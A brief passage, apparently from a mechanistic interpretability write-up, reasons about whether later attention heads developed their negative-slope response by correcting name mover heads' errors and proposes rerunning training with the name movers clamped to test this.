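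If the slopes were already negative when the name movers first became useful, the later heads could not have learned their response by correcting those name movers' errors. If the slopes turned negative only later, error correction would be a more likely explanation, and researchers could repeat the training with the name movers clamped to see whether the response still develops.
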